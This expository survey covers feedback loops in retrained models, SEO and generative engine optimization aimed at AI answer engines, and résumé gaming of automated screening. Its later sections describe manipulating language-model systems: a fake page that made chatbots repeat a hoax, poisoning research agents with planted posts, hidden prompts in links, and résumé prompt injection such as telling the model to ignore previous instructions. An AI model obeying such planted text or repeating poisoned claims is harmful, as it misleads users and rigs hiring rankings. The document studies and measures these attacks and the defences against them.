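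The paper proposes choosing at random among all the models trained so far. This mixture is nearly stable, however people respond, if the learning method does nearly as well over time as the best single model would have done in hindsight. One such method retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round. In the hiring example, retraining on only the latest round makes the estimate for the link swing between 80% and 50%. With pooled data, the estimate goes 80%, 59%, 63%, 59%, 61%, and so on towards 60%, the level at which copying stops being worthwhile. But a stable mixture can still make many mistakes, since stability requires only that no fixed model would have done better on the same data.

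### A retrained cut-off

The gap between stable and optimal is much larger in the earlier example of an institution that wants to pass everyone with a quality of at least 0.6. Everyone can inflate their score by up to 0.2. Suppose the institution starts with a cut-off of 0.60, finds out afterwards who was qualified, and looks at the people who scored exactly at the cut-off, where everyone who inflated a score ends up. If most of them are unqualified, it raises the cut-off by 0.02. For 1,000 applicants per round, this gives:

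| Cut-off | Lowest quality admitted | People at the cut-off | Unqualified among them | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 200 | 200 | Raise |
| 0.62 | 0.42 | 200 | 180 | Raise |
| 0.64 | 0.44 | 200 | 160 | Raise |
| 0.66 | 0.46 | 200 | 140 | Raise |
| 0.68 | 0.48 | 200 | 120 | Raise |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 200 | 100 | Stop |

With a cut-off of 0.70, the institution wrongly admits 100 people, or 10% of applicants. A cut-off of 0.80 would admit none wrongly because unqualified people would give up, but the institution can't see this until it raises the cut-off. Based on its current data, rejecting everyone at the cut-off would remove 100 wrong admissions and add 100 wrong rejections, so it has no reason to raise the cut-off further.

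Every cut-off from 0.70 to 0.80 is stable in this example. The theorem's guarantee of a single stable point doesn't apply, because a count of errors is not a strongly convex loss. An institution that raises its cut-off from below stops at 0.70, the stable cut-off with the most errors. One that started at 0.90 and lowered the cut-off whenever it found that it had turned away qualified people would stop at 0.80. Stopping at 0.70 does at least keep the social burden lower.

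Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, found a similar gap in simple problems of predicting a number. If the model shifts only the average of the data, the stable point and the optimum coincide in their set-up. If the model also affects how spread out the data are, then

PR(stable point) = PR(optimum) × (1 + s²/(1 − m)²)

where m and s are how much the average and the spread change per unit change in the model. With both at 0.5, retraining ends up with twice the lowest possible loss. Gaming may well have this effect on the spread, since some people can afford to inflate their scores and others can't.

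Kabra and Patel also show that retraining on the same limited number of cases each round never quite reaches the stable point. Chance errors in one model alter the data for the next, so they add up. When m is 0.5, the expected squared error from chance is eventually a third larger than it would be without feedback. The operator can solve this by collecting more cases each round or by penalizing changes to the model more and more heavily. In Kabra and Patel's example, a different penalty can move the stable point to the optimum, but the right size for that penalty depends on m, s and other quantities that the operator would have to estimate first.

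### Does retraining find what is real?

A more optimistic result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Earlier theorems treat the model's influence as a disturbance that has to be small. Hardt assumes instead that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model at all, and asks whether retraining finds it. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Watch time then depends on both quality and promotion:

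average outcome = α × (stable signal) + β × (current prediction)

The platform retrains with regularisation, a penalty of strength δ on large predictions. If f* is the stable signal and fₜ the current prediction, the next prediction is

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ)

and the process converges whenever the size of β is less than 1 + δ. The platform can therefore offset even a very strong influence by choosing a large enough penalty.

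Suppose video A has a quality of 6 and video B a quality of 3, but the first model predicts 1 minute for A and 4 for B. Let α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, so predictions have three times the weight of quality. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit, to 4.5 and 7.5, then 9.75 and 12.75, and A never overtakes B. With δ = 2, each new prediction is a sixth of the quality plus half of the old prediction:

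| Round | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 1.00 |

By the third round, the better video is ahead, and the predictions eventually converge to the same 2:1 ratio as the qualities. But their levels are wrong. People end up watching A for 0.5 × 6 + 1.5 × 2 = 6 minutes, three times the prediction. Hardt stresses that retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its size, which is enough for ranking videos. A lender that sets interest rates needs the actual probability of repayment, so it would have to correct the levels separately. Convergence can also be slow. If clicks depend 90% on a page's rank and 10% on its quality, retraining without a penalty still recovers quality eventually, but takes about 22 rounds to reduce the initial error tenfold.

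Gaming doesn't fit this result well. Hardt lets the mix of inputs change in almost any way, but for a given input, the outcome must be a fixed part plus a multiple of the prediction. When people manipulate their inputs, the outcome for a given input does depend on the model, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) notes for loan applicants. But it doesn't depend on the model in the way Hardt requires. The portfolio link went from 80% to 50% because different people were using it, not because the prediction had affected anyone's work.

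Mild gaming might still roughly meet the assumption. If the number of copyists rose smoothly with the reward for a link, the link's value would fall roughly in proportion to the prediction, like an influence with a negative β. Hardt's more general versions allow for this, and for influence that differs between inputs. The stable signal would then be the link's value when the model ignores it, and retraining would settle on a lower value. But copying may start abruptly, as in the hiring cycle above, and if it becomes so easy that everyone does it, the link no longer distinguishes anyone. Retraining can then recover a signal only from features that are hard to fake, if the model has any.

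### Late and missing outcomes

The theory so far assumes that the operator learns every outcome before it retrains. But an employer may need a year to judge a new analyst, and a loan can default long after the lender approves it. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides this delay by the time a change in the data takes to complete, and treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe. At a ratio of 2, the pattern that produced an outcome has disappeared by the time the operator learns of it. If the employer needs a year to judge an analyst and a new résumé trick spreads in six months, the ratio is 2, and each retraining fits the model to applicants who behaved differently from the current ones. A change in what the inputs mean is also most likely to go unnoticed during this delay, according to research cited in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

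*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proposes an interim estimate of a model's accuracy that counts each pending case according to the model's own probabilities. In tests on real data, this sometimes gave a good estimate of the share of positive cases the model caught, but only partly corrected other measures. The estimate depends on the accuracy of those probabilities, which gaming is likely to distort. With 500 portfolio links pending, a model trained on the old records would count 400 good analysts, when the true number is 250.

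A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it retrains only on the people it accepted. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this can lead arbitrarily far from the stable point even if nobody responds to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a feature value of −1 and one in ten a value of +1, and the lender's simple model can either treat the two groups alike or favour the +1 group. If the lender knew all the outcomes, retraining would make the model treat the groups alike. But once the lender accepts only the +1 group, it sees only those people repay, and retraining makes the model favour them as strongly as it can.

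Missing outcomes also prevent the institution in the cut-off example from discovering that it has been too strict, though it can still discover that it has been too lenient. If it starts at 0.90, it admits 300 people in 1,000, all of them qualified, so its record is perfect. It turns away another 100 qualified people but never learns how they would have done, so it stays at 0.90 instead of coming down to 0.80.

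Valdrighi and colleagues suggest assuming that rejected applicants' chance of repayment is near the bottom of a range estimated from similar applicants whom the lender accepted. They tested this in a simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The method came closer to the stable point than the alternatives they tried, including retraining on accepted applicants only. However, their main simulation assumes that a given profile always implies the same chance of repayment, which fits applicants who become more creditworthy better than those who game the model. The lender also needs to know how quickly that chance can change between similar applicants. It can't learn this from accepted applicants alone, but it could estimate it by accepting a few people at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tried to infer the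 missing outcomes for credit models and found only modest gains. They consider it much more promising to correct for the bias when evaluating a model.

Filling the gap with the model's own decisions is riskier. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, studied a college that records everyone its model accepts as qualified, adds a few cases judged by people, and retrains every year while applicants adapt. They prove that the acceptance rate rises every round, but the share of applicants who are actually qualified may fall after the first round. With few enough human judgements, the model eventually accepts everyone. In their experiments, the acceptance rate tended towards 100% on many datasets when there was one human judgement for every 20 by the model. Xie and Zhang assume that applicants who change their features become more qualified, so copying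 without real improvement would probably make the problem worse.

### When the system settles

Retraining is most likely to settle on a stable model when people respond gradually, outcomes arrive before behaviour changes again, and some of the features are hard to fake. More often, it helps only in part. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that how fast the operator and the users adapt relative to each other determines which side in effect moves first. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails to get past the current filter. But if the operator retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do better to write emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted. Ride-hailing drivers have also planned around an algorithm's reaction, by logging off together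 until the pricing algorithm raised fares and then coming back.

The operator and the people it scores can both be better off when people move first and the operator responds. Zrnic and colleagues prove this for a standard type of scoring model and for gaming that leaves true outcomes unchanged. Their model treats the population as a single player, though, which describes coordinated drivers better than job applicants who have never met.

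A system that has settled can start moving again when the cost of gaming changes. Hardt shows that when the signal and the model's influence vary over time, the effect of the starting point still fades under suitably regularised retraining, but the model need not approach any fixed one. In the cut-off example, suppose the cost of inflating a score halves after the institution has stopped at 0.70. Most people at the cut-off are then unqualified again, so the institution resumes raising it and stops five steps later at 0.80, where it wrongly admits 200 people in 1,000, twice as many as before. If the cost halves again, the institution stops at 1.00 and wrongly admits 400. If each outcome takes a year to arrive, the move from 0.70 to 0.80 takes five years.

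## Web pages written for search rankings and AI answers

For about thirty years, website owners have learned which signals raise a page's search rank and faked them. When a search company responds by giving a signal less weight, they move on to another. Many publishers now also practise generative engine optimization (GEO), editing content so that AI systems that write answers will retrieve, cite or recommend it.

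### From keywords to links to mass-produced pages

In the 1990s, web pages could include a keywords tag, a list of topics in the page's code that search engines could read but visitors didn't see. Several early engines used it for ranking. Adding a word to the tag took no effort, so owners filled it with popular search terms, many of them unrelated to the page. This matches the case in the earlier cut-off example where inflating a score takes no effort and no cut-off can separate the two groups. Google confirmed in 2009 that its web search ignored the tag.

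Google built its ranking largely on links. Its PageRank algorithm, from 1998, counts each link to a page as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that many others link to. Links were harder to fake than keywords because they had to come from other pages, but site owners soon began to buy and trade them. Google's current spam policies forbid paying for links to gain rank, sending someone a product in return for a post with a link, and signing forum comments with phrases such as "best pizza san diego". Advertisers may still buy links if the page's code labels them so that they don't count as votes.

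Another approach is to publish a page for every search people might make. In the late 2000s, companies known as content farms paid writers small sums for huge numbers of such pages, and Google changed its ranking in 2011 to demote them. Language models have since made these pages almost free to produce. Google's policies now prohibit "scaled content abuse", meaning publishing large numbers of pages that exist mainly to manipulate rankings and offer users little, whether people or software wrote them.

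### What happens to a page inside an answer engine

An AI answer engine, such as ChatGPT with web search or Google's AI Mode, typically turns the user's question into one or more search queries, retrieves candidate pages, reranks them, and passes the best few to a language model that writes the answer and cites some of them. A page that drops out at one step can't appear in later ones.

To test how edits affect a page's progress through these steps, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built an engine with the last three steps for *SAGEO Arena*. They collected 171,003 web pages for 2,700 questions in nine fields, from medicine to shopping. For each question, they ran the engine once and randomly picked one of the ten results that reached the language model. GPT-5-mini rewrote that page in one of ten styles without seeing the question. The researchers then put the new version back in the index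 and ran the question again.

**Query rewriting.** Publishers have the least influence at this stage because they don't see the queries. According to The Keyword, Google's AI Mode runs several searches at once for a single question, which is called query fan-out. Publishers can only try to cover more of the ways people might ask. In *Position*, a paper on the risks of GEO, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how GEO companies use language models to generate likely questions and then write text to match each one. But text that fits one wording closely may fit others badly. When Kim and colleagues reworded users' questions, the optimized pages became less visible under all four kinds of rewording, especially when the question became more general.

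**Retrieval.** The engine in *SAGEO Arena* finds candidates with BM25, a standard formula that rewards pages for containing the words of the query and favours shorter texts. It cuts each page into passages and ranks every passage on five elements. One is the passage itself. The other four belong to the page as a whole: its title, the short description that owners write for search results, its headings, and its schema markup, which is code that states facts such as a price or an author in a fixed format. The engine then adds up the five ranks:

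score = sum of 1/(κ + rank) over the five elements

where κ is a constant. With κ = 60, a common choice, a passage that ranks first on the four page-level elements and 100th on its own text scores 4/61 + 1/160 = 0.072. A passage that ranks 20th on everything scores 5/80 = 0.063, so the page with the better labels wins even though its text is a much poorer match.

Unsurprisingly, edits to these structural elements raised the share of pages in the top 20, on average from 58% to 71%. One edit changed the title "Panel Clarifies Advice" to "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance", which contains words people would search for. Kim and colleagues weighted all five elements equally but note that real search engines don't, so the gain on those engines could be smaller or larger.

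Rewriting the body text usually hurt retrieval. Some rewrites replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" with "somnolence", presumably to sound expert, which removed the words that users type. Technical vocabulary lowered the share of pages that ranked in the top 20 from 58% to 50%, partly because BM25 relies on exact words. With a retriever that compares meanings, the ten rewriting styles lowered the share only from 68% to 66% on average.

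After retrieval, a reranking model scores how well each passage answers the query, and keyword-heavy text loses its advantage. Kim and colleagues had three language models optimize the same pages and recorded which version ranked highest at each step. Llama 3.3 wrote short pages full of keywords, averaging 296 words, against 782 for GPT-5-mini. The Llama version won 42% of the comparisons at retrieval, but only 13% at reranking and 7% in the final answer, where GPT-5-mini won 73%. For a question about useful shortcuts in the text editor Vim, Llama's page began with an unrelated introduction, while the GPT page listed the shortcuts straight away. Another page lost rank because the rewrite had moved the answer further down, although the answer itself was intact.

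To write the answer, the language model receives ten passages and selects which to use. When Kim and colleagues asked it for the exact words behind each citation, most came from body text, so the text that gets a page cited seldom comes from the elements that helped the search find it. The order of the candidates matters too. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that product recommendations from four language models largely kept the order of the search results.

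The table shows how these effects combine.

| Edit | In top 20 at retrieval | In top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text only, average of ten styles | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Structural elements only, average | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both, average | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Both, adapted to each step | 75% | 80% | 58% |

The reranking figures overstate how much optimization hurts a page's ranking. Every page in the test started in the top ten, so the share in the top ten could not rise above its initial 100%, even if some pages moved up within the ten. Some pages had probably also got there partly by luck, and just polishing the grammar of the body text reduced the share to 91%. The test also left out pages that start lower, say in 40th place, whose owners have more to gain from optimization.

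Kim and colleagues designed the method in the last row after seeing the other results. It puts the main claim at the start of the text and key names and numbers in the structural elements, stays on topic, and adapts the style to the field. Because these rules came from the same experiments, the gain of eight percentage points may be smaller elsewhere. Shopping was the only field where all ten original styles reduced citations.

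### How much the methods gain

The term GEO comes from a paper of that name by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023. They rewrote web pages in various styles, measured the effect on answers to a set of 10,000 queries called GEO-bench, and reported gains in visibility of up to 40%. According to Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, adding quotations, statistics or citations worked best, and each raised visibility by roughly 25–40%.

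Visibility mainly meant the share of the answer that drew on the page, with extra weight for text near the top. If a page supplied 20% of an answer, a 40% gain would raise its share to 28%. The experiment gave the language model a fixed set of pages that always included the edited one, so it measured only the last of the four steps. In *SAGEO Arena*, where the page had to be found again, adding statistics to the body text lowered the citation rate from 50% to 48%, and adding quotations lowered it to 47%.

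Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had raised similar doubts in *C-SEO Bench* (2025). They tested rewriting methods on product recommendations and question answering in six domains, including cases where several competitors rewrote their pages at once. Most of the methods didn't help and several did harm. A page's position among the sources given to the model had far more effect than its style, which suggests that ordinary SEO still matters most.

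Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, looked at outright manipulation as well as rewriting. Their benchmark has nothing to do with the 2024 query set of nearly the same name. A language model receives a request such as "I am looking for a blender" and a list of up to ten items to rank. Each of 729 items takes a turn as the target, and only its description changes. Because language models favour some positions in a list, the researchers shuffle each list ten times and use the item's median rank. They define the gain as

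(rank before − rank after)/(number of items − 1)

so an item that moves from last to first scores 1, and one place in a list of ten is worth 0.11.

The 15 methods differ in how much access they need to the ranking model. Some calculate a string of text from its internal weights. One tests candidate sentences on the ranker and keeps the best. Most use another language model to rewrite the description in a certain style, without any access to the ranker.

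More access to the model didn't lead to larger gains, and a seller can do well without knowing how the system works. The strings calculated from the model's weights gained 0.03 at most, probably because they were tuned to different instructions from those the ranker received. Trial and error gained 0.18, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of the targets to first place. A rewrite that combined several styles gained 0.125 and moved 22% to first place.

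Nimase and colleagues also tested whether a platform could catch the edits. They asked a language model to judge whether each description contained text meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer, and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the untouched descriptions. A second filter looked for promotional words and phrases. In the table, each flagged description reverts to its original text and so gains nothing.

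| Edit | Gain | Flagged by the judge | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text calculated from weights (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trial and error, Llama as writer | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Trial and error, Qwen as writer | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Several styles combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
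| Added statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |

The two filters catch different edits, so using both removes more of them, but together they also flag 10% of honest descriptions. A filter for odd-looking text would miss most of the effective edits because those edits read more smoothly than the originals. Thresholds also don't transfer well between datasets. A threshold meant to flag about 5% of honest descriptions flagged 43% in a dataset that the researchers hadn't used to set it.

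All four ranking models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence, and no method gained more than 0.1 on it, less than one place in ten. Results also depend heavily on the test. The same StealthRank texts gained 0.25 under their developers' evaluation script and 0.05 under the common one. A seller who reads that a method raises visibility by 40% therefore can't tell what it would do on a live system.

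### Which brands appear in AI answers

Kumar studied live systems without changing any pages. He works for Ranqo, a company that sells tracking of brands in AI answers. He analysed 102,025 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Grok between March and May 2026 to track 102 brands, ranging from household names to small firms. On the first day of tracking, household names appeared in 73% of the answers to relevant questions that didn't mention them, such as a request for the best running shoes. Established mid-sized brands appeared in 44% and small ones in 11%.

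This shows how large the differences are, but it provides little evidence about whether optimization works, since few of the brands had tried to change anything. Kumar also sorted the brands by hand, using criteria such as press coverage and whether they had a Wikipedia article. Answer engines draw on this kind of material, so the result partly reflects the fact that brands with more written about them appear more often.

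A brand's own website accounted for only 2.9% of citations, while other companies' sites accounted for 75%. Ranked "best of" lists were the most common type of cited page, at 21% of all citations. A small company that wants to appear in AI answers may benefit more from getting onto other people's lists than from improving its own pages. Companies also have a reason to publish such lists themselves and put their own product first.

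Sellers of GEO services can easily mistake noise for success. Over five weeks, with the same questions, one mid-sized brand in the study went from appearing in 37% of Perplexity's answers to 62%, and from 45% of ChatGPT's answers to 20%. A consultant hired at the start could have taken credit for the increase on Perplexity or been blamed for the drop on ChatGPT.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews to name him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, according to The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026). In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, he explained that he had published one article on his little-visited personal website about a South Dakota contest that never took place, and had put himself first.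 Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact. He also invented several traffic police officers famous for their hula-hooping, and when the interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described two of them.

Hardly anyone else had written about either subject, so the engines had little to compare his claims with. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that named her as champion, the AI answer she tested still named Germain. Germain thinks this was probably because other pages, including his own BBC report exposing the hoax, had by then repeated his claim. A single false page can evidently determine an AI answer when little else covers the subject, but Notopoulos's attempt suggests that it has more trouble displacing a claim that other pages already repeat.

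Product recommendations are somewhere in between, because many pages cover them but many of those pages come from sellers. Germain mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best" questions cited a post in which a company ranked itself first. Kumar's 2.9% is compatible with this because it counts only citations of the brand he was tracking. He counts a rival's list that puts the rival first as another company's page.

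### Short posts that sway research agents

Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report with sources. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that these searches often lead back to the same few pages, many of which anyone can add to, so the extra reading may not dilute a false claim. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for each of 11 related questions that compared products.

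The researchers tested three open systems on 176 questions about topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. For each topic, they chose the page with user posts that searches returned most often. Whenever a search returned that page, they added about 13 words praising a made-up product or business to the short excerpt the agent received, without posting anything false on the real web.

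| System | Runs in which the search returned the altered excerpt | Reports naming the fake, when it did | Reports naming the fake, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

One report on Mexican restaurants in Austin recommended "Sol Azteca", which doesn't exist, alongside real restaurants. Results varied widely by subject. STORM named a fake roadside-assistance service every time it came across the text, but never named a fake cryptocurrency.

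The test assumes that the search engine would choose the planted sentence for its excerpt, which someone posting a comment can't control. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the agents full discussion threads as well, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three of them. The added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but when they retrieved it, they named the fake in 30–53% of their reports. In another test, with 460 questions about medical supplements, one system recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports. After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of an online supplement community changed their rules and said that people were already attempting this kind of manipulation.

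All three systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their reports, so the figures may not hold for current commercial agents. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without publishing false claims on the web, but they did examine which sources those agents cited. Pages with user-generated content made up 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, while OpenAI's agent cited only three such pages among 748 citations. Planted posts would therefore probably have far less effect on OpenAI's agent, although it may also read pages it doesn't cite.

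### What search companies allow

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. According to Search Engine Land, the definition had previously covered only techniques that deceive users or manipulate search systems into ranking content highly. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) says the change followed the BBC's report, but Google presented it as a clarification. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) likewise says that it introduces no new rules.

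Google penalizes sites that violate its policies by ranking them lower or removing them from its results. Its automated systems detect most kinds of violation, and staff can also review a site and take what it calls manual action. Besides paid links and mass-produced pages, the policies prohibit keyword stuffing, hidden text such as white letters on a white background, and cloaking, or showing a search engine different content from what visitors see. They also prohibit sending Google automated queries to check rankings without permission, which could affect companies that track their clients' visibility this way.

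The policies are less clear about a company that publishes an ordinary, visible list and puts itself first. None of the named practices quite fits a single page like this. Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, so it would have to decide whether the page is deceptive or merely biased. If a site hosts another company's content mainly to lend it the site's own good ranking, Google may penalise those pages, except in the European Economic Area, where it only ranks them separately from the rest of the site.

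Microsoft has also warned in its Bing guidelines that a site may lose rank or disappear from search results if it plants instructions for Bing's language models. But rules for web search don't cover every channel. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links containing hidden prompts. Clicking one triggered a prompt designed to steer the user's own assistant towards recommending a particular company.

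Google (2026) announced a guide to its AI search features with a section on common misconceptions about GEO. Search Engine Journal quotes the guide as saying that optimizing for AI search is "still SEO". According to the guide, publishers don't need, for example, an llms.txt file, a proposed type of file that describes a website to language models. Google has an interest in discouraging tricks, but its general advice agrees with the finding in *SAGEO Arena* that titles and headings still matter a great deal.

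### Does optimization make pages better?

Publishers often defend optimization by saying it makes pages clearer and better sourced. Wen and colleagues agree that a merchant's use of GEO isn't inherently harmful, and Google recommends "unique, non-commodity content" in its guide.

The evidence mostly supports the claim about clarity. A title that names the subject and an answer in the first paragraph help both readers and search engines. In *SAGEO Arena*, padding and obscure vocabulary tended to lower a page's position, which gave publishers some reason to avoid them. These edits seem to improve the page, at least if quality means how easily readers can find and use the information.

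The claim about sourcing is weaker. In *GEO-BENCH*, a language model added the quotations and statistics in a single pass, and the scoring didn't check whether they were true. All four ranking models still moved these descriptions up. An authoritative tone, which requires no new evidence, raised descriptions almost as much as statistics did. But a model of the type that many engines use for reranking moved descriptions with added quotations down and left those with added citations about where they were. None of these experiments asked human readers whether the edited pages were better, so they can't show whether the edits raised average quality, the test Miller and colleagues use to distinguish improvement from gaming.

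Filters may penalize publishers who add real evidence. The judge in *GEO-BENCH* flagged about three quarters of the descriptions with added quotations or statistics, but only a tenth of those with a more authoritative tone. If a shopping site relied on this judge, a seller who added real test results could be more likely to lose rank than one who called the same product "the ultimate choice".

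## Job applications written for automated screening

Employers often receive more applications than anyone can read, so they use software to help decide which ones a recruiter sees. To get through this screening, job applicants use many of the same methods as web publishers. They copy words from the job advertisement, hide text in their résumés and have language models write their cover letters.

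### From file to shortlist

Suppose the company that hires data analysts now screens applications in four steps. Real systems vary, but many work roughly like this.

Software first extracts the text from each résumé file and sorts it into fields such as skills, experience and education. It takes whatever text the file contains, visible or not, so hidden text gets in at this step. The step can also hurt honest applicants, for example if the software extracts the lines of a two-column résumé in the wrong order.

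A filter then compares the fields with the advertisement. If the company asks for "SQL" and "data visualisation", the filter may reject someone who "built dashboards from database queries", although that is much the same work. Applicants therefore learn to repeat the advertisement's exact words, which people without those skills can do just as easily.

Next, a language model scores or ranks the remaining résumés. *ConFit v3* (2026), a system for matching résumés to jobs, prompts a language model to check each résumé against mandatory criteria such as degrees and licences, compare the candidates, and list them from best to worst. Applicants who hide instructions to a language model in their résumés are targeting this step. Polished prose written by another language model may also raise a résumé's score.

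After the automated screening, a recruiter reads the top-ranked applications. A good cover letter can still help at this stage, but hidden text doesn't, and the recruiter may wonder why the visible text of a high-scoring résumé never mentions the required skills.

The language model's score can depend a good deal on presentation. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five résumés for each, all with the same facts. One was a plain list of bullet points. The others added padding, used paragraphs, imitated the polish of an AI writing tool, or contained errors typical of text extraction. Six small open models scored every résumé separately. Switching both candidates in a pair from the plain version to the same alternative changed the models' ranking of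 the two in 29–46% of cases.

Some of these changes corrected an earlier error or broke a tie, and a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified. But even Llama 3.1, the most accurate model, which put the stronger candidate ahead in 78% of unequal pairs, changed 30% of its verdicts. Two keyword formulas changed only 4–5% of theirs, partly because the rewrites kept the key phrases, but the formulas put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time. Chen and Xiao didn't test commercial models or complete screening systems, which may be steadier.

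### Hidden text in real résumés

For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched for hidden text in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. Prompt injection usually means planting text in a language model's input to make it do something its user didn't intend. The researchers also count hidden lists of skills as prompt injection.

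The Hybrid Cascade Detector, one of two detectors built to find attempts to manipulate résumé screening, starts with four simple rules. They flag text smaller than 4 points, text whose colour nearly matches the background, areas where the pixels hardly vary, and areas that should show text but have almost no ink. The rules flag something in only about 2% of résumés. A language model then reads the flagged passages and judges whether each is an attempt at manipulation or something harmless, such as a fragment of a watermark.

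The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer instead compares what a person would see with the text a machine extracts. It turns each page into an image, then gives the images and the extracted text to a model, which looks for words that are in the file but not visible on the page. This can catch tricks that the four rules don't cover, but on long résumés the model sometimes reported plainly visible text as hidden.

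Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés. They both flagged 517, and all 100 of these that the researchers checked by hand contained deliberately hidden text. The detectors disagreed on another 361, and only about half of those the researchers checked were genuine cases. The researchers used the cascade detector for the full collection because it was 18 times faster and cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

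The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases, but hand checks suggest that about one in seven flags is a false alarm.

Most of the hidden text in the flagged résumés was ordinary professional content, especially lists of skills, and some applicants had pasted in the job's requirements word for word. Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instructions, and only a few applicants had written commands such as "Hire Me" or told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Most applicants who hide text therefore seem to be targeting the keyword filter rather than the language model. Two general-purpose prompt-injection detectors found only 5% and 7% of the confirmed cases, because a hidden list of programming languages is worded like a visible one.

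Applicants were hiding text in résumés before language models were used to screen them. In the part of the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. A second set of résumés, from mid-2024 onwards, shows a similar decline, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. But hireEZ was processing more and more applications, so the estimated number with hidden text kept rising. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the peak and fear of detection caused the decline, but they didn't test either explanation.

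The data contain no hiring decisions, so they can't show whether hiding text helped anyone. The detectors also can't determine whether applicants had the skills listed in the hidden text. Some may have lied, while others may have listed real skills in words they thought the filter would recognise.

### What one added sentence can do

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether injected text can change a ranking. The researchers gave a language model a job description for an IT support specialist and ten fictional résumés in random order, and asked it to rank the candidates. In one set of pools, all the candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In another set, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five.

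One résumé then received an extra sentence that added no qualifications. The sentence was either praise for the applicant ("This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate") or an instruction to the model to rate the applicant above everyone else, whatever the résumé contained. The table shows how many places the résumé gained on average.

| Résumé with the extra sentence | Type of sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
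|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| One of ten equal candidates | Instruction | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | Praise | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | Instruction | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | Instruction | 6.5 | 2.6 |

The gain of 4.2 places is close to the maximum. With ten equal candidates, the average starting rank is 5.5, so a résumé that always moved to first place would gain 4.5 places on average. With GPT-4o-mini, praise improved the résumé's rank in only 7% of rounds, while the instruction improved it in 60%.

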